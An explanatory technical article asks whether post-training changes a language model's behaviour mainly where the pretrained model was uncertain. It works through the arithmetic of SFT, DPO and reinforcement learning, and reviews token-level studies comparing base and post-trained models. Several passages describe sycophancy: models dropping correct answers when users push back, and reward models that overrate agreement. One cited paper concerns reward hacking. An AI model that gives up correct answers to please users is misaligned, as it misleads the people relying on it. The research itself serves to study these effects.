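# Does Post-Training Change Behavior Mainly Where the Pretrained Model Is Uncertain?

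## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training is any later training of the same weights to make the model answer questions, follow instructions and behave in ways its developers and users want.

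One claim about post-training is that it mostly changes behavior where the base model was uncertain and leaves confident behavior largely alone. For example, a base model might answer "seven" with 99% probability when asked how many days are in a week, but split evenly between wine and flowers when asked what a dinner guest should bring. If the claim is right and the people who rate the model's answers during post-training prefer flowers, the model might afterwards recommend flowers nine times out of ten and still almost always answer "seven".

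That outcome is unsurprising, but it has several possible explanations. Training may push less hard on confident answers. It may push equally hard on all answers but barely change the probability of one that started at 99%. Or "seven" may have stayed in place because training never rewarded "eight". These explanations predict different results when a reward does favor "eight", and we need some terms to tell them apart.

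### What each stage of training does

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.01 if the model gave that token a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the resulting model approximates how language continues in a given context. Later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a removable filter, so no separate mechanism protects well-learned facts. If confident behavior survives post-training, the cause is how the training works or what it rewards.

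Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to a much smaller set of example conversations, but computes it only on the assistant's replies. The model learns to imitate the examples, so if they recommend flowers, the probability of flowers rises.

Preference optimization starts from comparisons instead. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too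 far from its starting point, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the model's answer, for instance by comparing its final number with the known solution to a math problem.

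Developers often run all of these in sequence. Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a rerun of the smaller OLMo 2 1B, in which DPO started from the finished SFT model and RLVR from the finished DPO model, with a coefficient of only 0.01 on the penalty for straying from the reference model. This matters for the claim because the reference model in preference optimization is usually not the base model. If the base model is split evenly between two answers, the split may be 80–20 by the time preference optimization begins.

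### Measuring how sure a model is

Log-odds are a better scale than probability for measuring how hard training pushes, because probability is bounded by 0 and 1 while log-odds have no bounds. The log-odds between two options are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so an even split gives 0 and a 99 to 1 split gives 4.6. An answer's margin over a rival is the log-odds between the two, and it has a separate margin for each rival. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital with 90% probability, Sydney with 9% and Melbourne with 1%, Canberra's margin is 2.3 over Sydney and 4.5 over Melbourne.

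Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across all the options. In bits, it is the sum over options of p × log₂(1/p), and low entropy means the model is confident. Calibration measures how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given 80% probability are correct. A model can have a large margin and very low entropy and still be wrong.

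The table shows the effect of lowering an answer's log-odds by 2 and by 5, starting from four different probabilities, when the answer has only one alternative.

| Starting probability | Log-odds | Entropy (bits) | After a push of 2 | After a push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.72 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.08 | 93% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.01 | 99.3% | 87% |

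The smaller push lowers the probability of the evenly split answer by 38 percentage points and that of the 99% answer by only 6. So training that pushes equally hard everywhere can seem to leave confident answers mostly unchanged when the change is measured in probability. This happens only when the push is small compared with the margin. The larger push lowers the evenly split answer by 49 points, nearly all it had, and the 99% answer by 59 points, making "seven" the less likely reply.

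### Three things "uncertain" can mean

The most literal meaning of uncertainty is a spread-out next-token distribution, which is easy to compute but also easy to misread. A model may split its probability between opening with "Paris" and opening with "The capital is" even if it always names Paris as the capital. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that token-level probability mixes variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. A common remedy is semantic entropy, for which researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups.

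Token entropy and semantic entropy can differ widely. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples on the same question produced four different answers, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Five samples from a distribution that concentrated would almost always give the same answer, so the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same step under the same sampling settings. Any finding that training acts on "uncertain" tokens therefore depends on how the researchers measured uncertainty.

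"Uncertain" can also mean that the model doesn't know the fact, which often but not always makes its answers vary. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently gave "The Gangster" as Walter Matthau's first movie, where the answer key has "The Kentuckian". The paper also sorts trivia questions by how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases of the question and repeated samples. The failure rate was 17% for the questions where answers varied least and 83% for those where they varied most. If post-training leaves confident answers unchanged, it will therefore leave some wrong answers in place.

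Missing knowledge is harder to measure than spread. Taparia and colleagues tried to isolate it more directly by training five slightly different copies of a model and checking whether the copies disagreed, but on the trivia questions this disagreement predicted errors no better than chance.

The last meaning is uncertainty about disposition, such as how warm to sound, how long a response to give, or whether to give way when a user objects. A model can assign high probability to a fact without strongly favoring either defending it or giving way. The two probabilities are separate because they depend on different prompts. One is the probability of answering "seven" to a plain question, and the other is the probability of sticking to "seven" after the user writes "I don't think that's right."

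Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) measured both in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked three models 100 questions from each of two factual tests in six languages, then challenged the answers in four ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an emotional appeal. Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, scoring 70% and 73% on the two tests, but it abandoned 64% and 63% of its right English answers when challenged. In Japanese, its least accurate language, it abandoned 10% and 25%. GPT 5.4 mini was the most accurate of the three models and also abandoned its right answers least often, so higher accuracy does not in general go with abandoning more right answers.

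A right answer to one multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess, so it tells us little about the margin behind it. All three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows their resulting behavior but not how training changed it. It does show that a model can answer correctly and then fail to keep that answer. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) changed how readily a model yields to a contrary source by targeting that behavior with preference optimization.

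### A weak reading and a strong reading

The weak reading of the claim is that probabilities change most where the base model is undecided. One could test this by sorting many behaviors by their probability in the base model, applying post-training, and plotting the change in percentage points. The weak reading is wrong if behaviors the base model was confident about change as much as those it was undecided about. The table shows how this could happen even if training treats every behavior alike, as long as its pushes are large.

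Some existing counts loosely support the weak reading. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts the questions a model got right before post-training and wrong after it. Across nearly 30 pairs of models, SFT and reinforcement learning applied to base models caused low to moderate forgetting overall. The support is loose because a model can answer correctly without being confident, and because developers rarely reward a model for unlearning arithmetic or history.

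On the strong reading, training shifts the log-odds themselves less where the base model is confident. A result can refute this reading without refuting the weak one. Suppose the reward favors the rival answer equally in both examples, and the log-odds of the wine-or-flowers answer and the days-of-the-week answer both shift by 2. The strong reading is then false, even though the first answer's probability moved 38 percentage points and the second's moved 6.

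The condition about equal reward matters because base models tend to be confident where they are right, and raters tend to like right answers, so ordinary training rarely pushes against confident answers. Researchers who ignore this will see small shifts on confident answers and attribute them to confidence. A cleaner design takes one behavior, changes only its starting probability and then trains every version the same way, much as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does by fine-tuning models toward or away from a target string before reinforcement learning. A fair test also has to read probabilities directly from the model or draw a very large number of samples, because a hundred sampled answers cannot distinguish 99% from 99.9%, a gap of 2.3 in log-odds.

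### Preference optimization or all of post-training

The claim is easier to defend for preference optimization than for post-training as a whole. Preference optimization constrains the model to stay close to a reference model, and in theory its best solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the reward. SFT has no such constraint. With good enough demonstrations, it can teach the model behavior that it would not have produced by itself, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, while reinforcement learning that is strongly constrained to stay close to the reference model may only amplify behavior that was already available.

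Evidence on whole pipelines bears on the broader claim. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's gemma-4-31B with 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online store. The base model had mixed results on 87.6% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts but not on others. After post-training, that share fell to 30.0%, while the share of tasks the model always solved rose from zero to 26.0% and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Post-training turned many tasks with mixed results into consistent successes or consistent failures, much as the weak reading predicts. However, the base model had no task it always solved, so the comparison can't show what post-training does to consistent successes. The full training recipe also isn't public, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from preference optimization.

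In reinforcement learning, the model's confidence may matter mainly because it affects which actions the model samples, and training cannot reward an action that the model never tries. In the small artificial world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the base model's habit persisted when too few batches of attempts contained a success with the new action. Above about 35 such batches, training overturned the habit and the new action spread to other rules. That threshold is specific to that world and training recipe. If larger models behave the same way, their confident behavior will persist only until the alternative has succeeded often enough.

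### Where the idea comes from

The claim comes from the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 selected examples, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared aligned and base models more directly and found that 77.7% of the tokens an aligned model chose were also the base model's top choice.

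The LIMA result shows that a small amount of post-training data can have a large effect, but not which parts of the model's behavior changed. The superficial alignment hypothesis was also loosely worded, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Critics took it to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and found many tasks where it does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it as the claim that, with access to a pretrained model, a short program is enough to do well on many hard tasks. In their experiments, a program of 151 kilobytes could be enough.

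In that form the hypothesis implies neither reading of the claim, because a short program can change a model's behavior drastically, even where the model was nearly certain. For example, an instruction to insist that a week has eight days fits in under a hundred bytes, and if the model obeys, it abandons an answer to which it gave 99% probability.

The claim would matter most where the reward is flawed. Suppose raters like agreement a little too much and the reward model learns to score it above accuracy. If the strong reading holds, a model that knows more has more answers that this error would barely change, so better pretraining would be a partial safeguard. If only the weak reading holds, knowledge makes correct answers harder to change, but enough training against them would still change them. And if the error increases the model's general tendency to defer to users, the model could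 keep every fact it learned in pretraining and still agree with a user who says a week has eight days.

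## What the training objectives predict

Preference optimization usually trades a high reward against distance from the reference model. The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take responses from the trained model, work out how much more probable each one is than it was under the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Training then aims to maximize

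average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is a positive number that developers choose. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β makes departures cheap. The problem has an exact solution, which shows what an ideal training run would do to confident and unsure behavior. Real runs may stop far from that solution, and most of the case for the strong reading depends on this.

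### The exact solution

Let R(y) be the reference model's probability for a response y, P(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is the sum over all responses of P(y) × [r(y) − β log(P(y)/R(y))]. Now define a target distribution

T(y) = R(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result turns the sum into β log Z − β × (the KL divergence of P from T). The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when P equals T, so T is the single best solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

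So a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels in any comparison of two responses, which leaves

new log-odds = old log-odds + reward difference/β.

The last term, the scaled reward difference, is the push on the log-odds, and the model's confidence does not enter it.

A scaled difference of 2 in favor of the rival answer is the smaller push from the earlier table. It lowers an answer's probability from 50% to 12%, but from 99% only to 93%. A scaled difference of 6 lowers the 50% answer to 0.2% and the 99% answer to 20%. The slope of a probability p against its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so a very small push changes the 50% answer's probability about 25 times as much. But the slope grows as the 99% answer's probability falls, so tripling the push from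 2 to 6 increases that answer's drop from 6 percentage points to 79.

A behavior flips, meaning that the rival becomes more likely, once the reward difference divided by β exceeds the behavior's log-odds under the reference model. For an answer at 99%, those log-odds are 4.6. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this prediction in a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One option had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the other had 1.0 and about −5.95. The formula predicts a flip at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation the higher-reward option became the more likely one between 0.15 and 0.10.

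The weak reading therefore follows from arithmetic as long as the pushes from training are small compared with the margins they act on. The exact solution does not support the strong reading, because equal rewards shift the log-odds equally at every level of confidence.

A behavior usually covers many responses, such as the many ways a model can say "seven". The formula applies directly to their total probability only if they all earn the same reward. Otherwise, the shift depends on the average of exp(reward/β) within each behavior, and the highest-scoring phrasings dominate that average. Suppose every "seven" response has a scaled reward (reward/β) of 0, while 90% of the "eight" responses also have 0 and the other 10% have 6. The wrong answer, "eight", scores only 0.6 higher on average, but the log-odds shift toward it by 3.7. A reward model that overrates one persuasive style of wrong answer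 can therefore shift the model toward that answer much more than the same average error spread evenly would.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model supplies the prior, exp(reward/β) acts as the evidence, and the exact solution is the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior was, but someone who was 99% sure will probably keep their opinion after seeing it, while someone who was 50% sure may not.

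In this comparison, the "evidence" is only whatever the reward favors. If raters like agreement too much, that preference enters the formula in the same way as a genuine correction. Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not yet explain some regularities in real training, such as average reward rising roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

RLVR with a KL penalty differs only in the source of its reward, so the same solution applies, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains.

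*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how DPO approaches it by another route. DPO's inventors solved the formula for the reward, which gives β log(P(y)/R(y)) plus a constant. They put that expression into a standard model of human choice, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one response over another equal the difference in their rewards. This gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on pairs of responses.

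The shift can therefore be calculated from rater preferences. If 70% of raters prefer the rival answer, the reward difference is 0.85. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 99% probability falls to 98%. With β at 0.1, the shift in log-odds is 8.5 and the same answer falls to 2%. A moderate majority of raters can overturn a nearly certain answer, provided there is enough data, the model of human choice is accurate and training reaches the optimum.

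### Why reinforcement learning may be slow to change confident answers

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, and the rival to a 99% answer appears in only one response in a hundred.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the speed of change for an idealized model that has a separate adjustable score for each option and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. With two options and no KL penalty, their equation reduces to

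speed of change in log-odds = 2p(1 − p) × reward difference.

Here the log-odds themselves move 25 times more slowly when an answer has 99% probability than when it has 50%, which matches the strong reading. Solving the equation shows that, compared with an answer that starts at 80%, one that starts at 99% takes about 17 times as long to lose its lead, and one that starts at 99.9% takes about 155 times as long.

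Sampling makes the progress uneven as well as slow. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With eight responses per group, the chance that at least one contains the rival is 99.6% when the answer and its rival are equally likely, 7.7% when the answer has 99% probability, and 0.8% when it has 99.9%.

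GRPO also divides each response's advantage (its reward minus the group average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one feature separates the rewards, this division cancels the size of the difference, so a slight reward bias toward the wrong answer produces as strong an update as a severe one. A confident answer is then still partly protected because the model rarely samples the alternative, but it is no safer when the reward error is small.

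SFT and DPO behave differently. Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived their updates in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. In SFT, the strength of the update depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the example response, so it is largest where the model confidently disagrees with the example. In DPO, it depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses compared with the reference model. At the first step that separation is zero for every pair, so the update is equally strong for all pairs. The table applies these results to the same idealized two-option model and shows how fast each method first shifts the log-odds toward the rival, relative to that method's speed at an even split.

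| Starting probability of the answer | Maximizing average reward | DPO | SFT on the rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 1 | 2.0 |

In this setting, the strong reading holds for reinforcement learning, fails for DPO, and is reversed for SFT. Real language models share their weights across all prompts and responses, so the numbers are only a rough guide to their behavior.

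### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result that covers language models in general. The expected gradient for a prompt is the average update that the prompt contributes. Its size is at most

6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's weights affect its output scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. If all the responses that a model is likely to give earn about the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, however low that reward is. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the model converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It extends to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm,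 when the model has changed little since the start of the current PPO iteration.

The condition concerns variation in reward, which is different from confidence. A model that gives a thousand different wrong answers is very unsure, but σ is zero if they all score zero. A model that always answers "seven" will still get varying rewards if raters like warmth and its tone ranges from warm to curt. The theorem also gives only an upper limit. For two options, that limit is about a third as high when the model gives one option 99% probability as it is at an even split, whereas the exact calculation gives a 25-fold drop.

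To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Razin and colleagues trained the small models GPT-2 and T5-base on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's responses all received similarly low rewards. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial spread of rewards across a prompt's responses and the later change in the prompt's average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. So reinforcement learning changed the average reward mainly on prompts where rewards already varied, while SFT also changed it on other prompts.

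That result could also have occurred because the models never sampled a good response. To test this, the researchers built classification tasks small enough to compute the gradient exactly. Each example had several correct labels during pretraining but only one during the second stage, and for some examples pretraining had never treated that label as correct. Reinforcement learning could not learn these new labels in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, whereas SFT learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², while the time for SFT grows no faster than log(1/σ).

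This is the best theoretical support for the strong reading, but a little SFT can remove the protection. On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or a bonus for entropy did not help reinforcement learning. An initial round of SFT raised the reward that reinforcement learning reached in training from 0.10 to 0.54. An SFT round with 1% of the examples and 40% of the training steps still led to 96% of that reward. Most developers run SFT before reinforcement learning, so a confident answer in the base model is protected from reinforcement learning only if the SFT examples did not make a competing answer more likely.

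In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rewards learned from human feedback, which the 2023 experiments had not used, on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Training can therefore be very slow with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives similar scores to the responses that the language model usually produces. It can be faster with a less accurate reward model that separates those responses more widely. The theory assumes exact gradients, and some of its theorems also assume a separate adjustable score for every response, but the experiments used ordinary models and sampled gradients.

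Developers have begun to use the same relationship for forecasting. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), GRPO reinforces a behavior in each batch in proportion to the share of responses that show it, multiplied by their average advantage. The developers fitted one learning constant to a single run and used it to predict reward gains across 318 post-training runs, starting from the model after SFT. Their predictions were more accurate when they used both prevalence and advantage than when they used prevalence alone, and the prevalence of some behaviors changed dramatically during reinforcement learning. A behavior's starting probability therefore matters, but the reward can outweigh it.

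### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

A vanishing gradient limits what the model learns from a single prompt, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on prompts where the model is unsure can therefore change its answers to prompts where it is sure.

Ren and Sutherland describe this effect by splitting the change that a small training step on one prompt makes to the log-probabilities on another into a product of three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current output and what the training example calls for. The second measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts, based on how its outputs on each depend on the weights. The third keeps the probabilities on the other prompt summing to 1, and it is the only factor that depends directly on the model's confidence on that prompt.

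That last factor subtracts the same number from the log-probability of every option, so it cancels in the log-odds between any two of them. Training on one prompt therefore shifts the log-odds of a confident answer to another prompt as much as those of an unsure one, as long as both prompts are equally similar to the training prompt. Suppose raters reward a model for agreeing with users about matters of taste, where its responses vary and the gradient is large. This training could also make the model more likely to agree with a user who insists that a week has eight days, even if it has never given that answer in training. The size of this effect depends on the similarity factor, which the theory does not predict.

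Researchers observed that models learning the example responses during SFT also became more likely to answer one training question with the response to a different one. Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits in a small simulated policy became more common when they happened to correlate positively with the reward and less common when they correlated negatively.

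### How DPO can strengthen a confident answer

DPO can also raise the probability of a model's most likely response, even when that response isn't in the training data. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the part of the DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected response.

Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. In an idealized model with a separate score for each token, a single large step gives 88%, 11% and 0.2%. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gains eight, mostly from the middle token. This shift toward the most likely token is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely to begin with. If the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the upward push on one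 cancels this side effect of the downward push on the other. But two full responses soon diverge, and from then on the pushes apply to different contexts.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from a public dataset in each experiment. The responses in the pairs came from people or other models. During DPO, almost every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

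As a remedy, they included the rejected responses in the earlier SFT stage, so that DPO would no longer lower the probability of responses that were already very unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's responses over the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss has high curvature, and proposes an optimizer that dampens them.

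The squeezing effect in DPO favors the response that was already most likely, whether it is true or false, so DPO can appear to preserve the model's existing beliefs. But when the most likely response is the one being rejected, DPO lowers its probability and the second most likely response gains the most.

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found a related tendency in reinforcement learning. Because the model's internal representations of different texts are often similar, rewarding a sampled token tends to raise that token's probability in other contexts too. Since the model samples its most likely tokens most often, its output becomes more concentrated. This explains why confident behavior becomes entrenched when it earns a positive reward, but it does not prevent training from changing confident behavior that the reward penalizes.

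### When confidence should fail to protect

A small β is the simplest way to overcome a margin. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 100 at the optimum, far more than the margin of any answer to a short factual question. The rerun of OLMo 2 1B described earlier used 0.01 in its RLVR stage. With that β, a reward difference of 0.05 would flip an answer with 99% probability if training reached the optimum.

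Korbak and colleagues point out that with no KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. The starting probability then affects only how long training takes. In practice, the length of training may matter more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. If so, many confident answers remain because training ended early, and a developer who trains longer on the same reward should expect to lose some of them.

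Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the current model so that training can continue. The pushes from each round then add up. With a scaled reward difference of 2 per round, a 99% answer falls to 93%, then 64%, then 20%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, training through k such rounds has the same optimum as training once with β divided by k. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, but training in rounds achieved a higher true reward, so the path of training matters as well as its endpoint. The pushes also add up when a developer runs DPO and then RLVR, if both rewards favor the same rival.

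Dense rewards, which give credit for intermediate steps or partial success, weaken the protection that vanishing gradients give to answers the model already favors. They give different scores to responses that would otherwise tie, so the model can learn to move toward a rival answer before it has produced that answer in full. Variety in the training tasks may have a similar effect. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a way of reasoning that starts with a lower probability can still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. That model concerns a general strategy that succeeds across many tasks, so it fits a habit such as deferring to users better than a single fact.

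With offline data, meaning responses that the model did not write itself, the model can learn an alternative to its usual response without having to sample it first. SFT updates the model most strongly where the example contradicts a confident answer. DPO is less predictable because its updates can weaken well before the preferred response overtakes the usual one. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the usual response starts 50 log-odds units ahead of the preferred one, which is possible for long texts. By the time DPO has closed 30 units of that gap, its updates have fallen to about a tenth of their initial strength, and the usual response is still 20 units ahead.

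Two papers on models that answer questions about images report this kind of failure. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can hardly teach a response that is extremely unlikely under the reference model. Its remedy is to run SFT on the corrected responses before DPO. SFT makes those responses likely, which removes most of the original answer's probability advantage over them. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) finds that a model's dominant false descriptions remain dominant after DPO on other models' responses, and that training on the model's own responses suppresses them directly.

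## Token-by-token comparisons of base and post-trained models

The most direct way to see what post-training changed is to run a base model and its post-trained version on the same text. At each position, both models predict the next token from the same preceding text, so any difference in their predictions comes from post-training. After "A week has", both might give "seven" a probability of 99%. At the start of a reply to a user, the base model might spread its probability over dozens of opening words, while the post-trained model gives "Sure" 90%.

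Token-by-token comparisons show how much each position contributes to the KL divergence that preference optimization penalizes. On text sampled from the trained model, the divergence between the two models over whole responses equals the sum of their average next-token divergences at each position. Researchers can therefore find the positions that account for most of the change and check whether the base model was uncertain there.

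### Chat models and their base models

Lin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models token by token in 2023, using three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The post-trained model wrote an answer, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens. They called a position "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower. They found that 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. By their count, only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in each pair. Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry". In an answer that named the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed and its weight and length were mostly unshifted.

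Ranks are a coarse measure. A top-ranked token whose probability fell from 99.9% to 60% still counts as unshifted, and so does one whose probability rose from 40% to 99%. The three classes also mix positions where the base model's uncertainty was low with positions where it was high.

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) sorted positions by the base model's confidence. When Llama-2-70b's top token had a probability below 10%, the chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time on a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers also looked for shifted positions, again defined as those where the chat model's top token ranked below third in the base model. Positions where the base model's top probability was under 50% made up 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted ones. Positions under 50% were therefore more than 30 times as likely to be shifted as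 the rest.

This fits the weak reading, but part of the gap follows from the definition. If the top token has a probability of 50%, a token ranked fourth or lower must gain at least 1.1 in log-odds relative to it to take first place. If the top token has 99%, the required gain is at least 5.7. If it has under 10%, several tokens may be almost tied, and a small change can alter which one ranks first. Training that shifted log-odds by the same amount everywhere would produce the same kind of pattern.

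The researchers then used the finding to improve a base model without training it. They let Llama-2-70b write answers, and whenever its top next-token probability fell below 40%, they inserted a word from the much smaller Llama-2-7b-chat. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the combination scored 57.9%, compared with 33.8% for the large base model, 42.5% for the small chat model and 56.7% for the large chat model. Across the model families they tested, the method changed only around 10% of tokens. With Gemma 2, the combination scored 70.3%, a little below the large chat model's 74.4%. Changes at uncertain positions can therefore produce most of the improvement from post-training on these tests. Because the method leaves confident predictions unchanged, the results don't show how much ordinary post-training changes them.

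### Reinforcement learning on math problems

Most recent token-level studies examine RLVR, usually on competition mathematics. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) first measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was at each of more than a million tokens it wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.014 bits, and only a fifth had more than 0.97 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. The uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the most predictable were often word endings and pieces of formulas.

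They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. After 1,360 steps, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same for the base and trained models. Training changed entropy mainly at positions where it was already high. But if a model went from 99% on "seven" to 99% on "eight", its entropy would stay the same, so this comparison can miss a change from one confident answer to another.

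In another experiment, Wang and colleagues applied updates only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with ordinary training, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Training only on the other 80% of positions made results much worse. Updates at uncertain positions were thus enough for the improvement. However, the larger model did better when the confident positions were left out, which suggests that ordinary training also has an effect through those positions.

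In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the full predictions of base and post-trained models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no token in common. They measured the divergence on text that the post-trained models wrote for AIME problems, with Qwen2.5-32B as the main base model. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe based on GRPO.

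The base model had been confident at most of the positions that barely changed. With SimpleRL, the positions that changed strongly were mostly those where the base model had been uncertain. With DAPO, they covered a wide range of entropy and included some where the base model had been confident.

At the strongly changed positions, over 80% of the DAPO model's top tokens were among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had a base probability below 1%. If the base model gives one token a probability above 99%, every other token must have less than 1%. So DAPO can have replaced a top token with a base probability above 99% at no more than about 5% of the strongly changed positions, or fewer than 1% of all positions.

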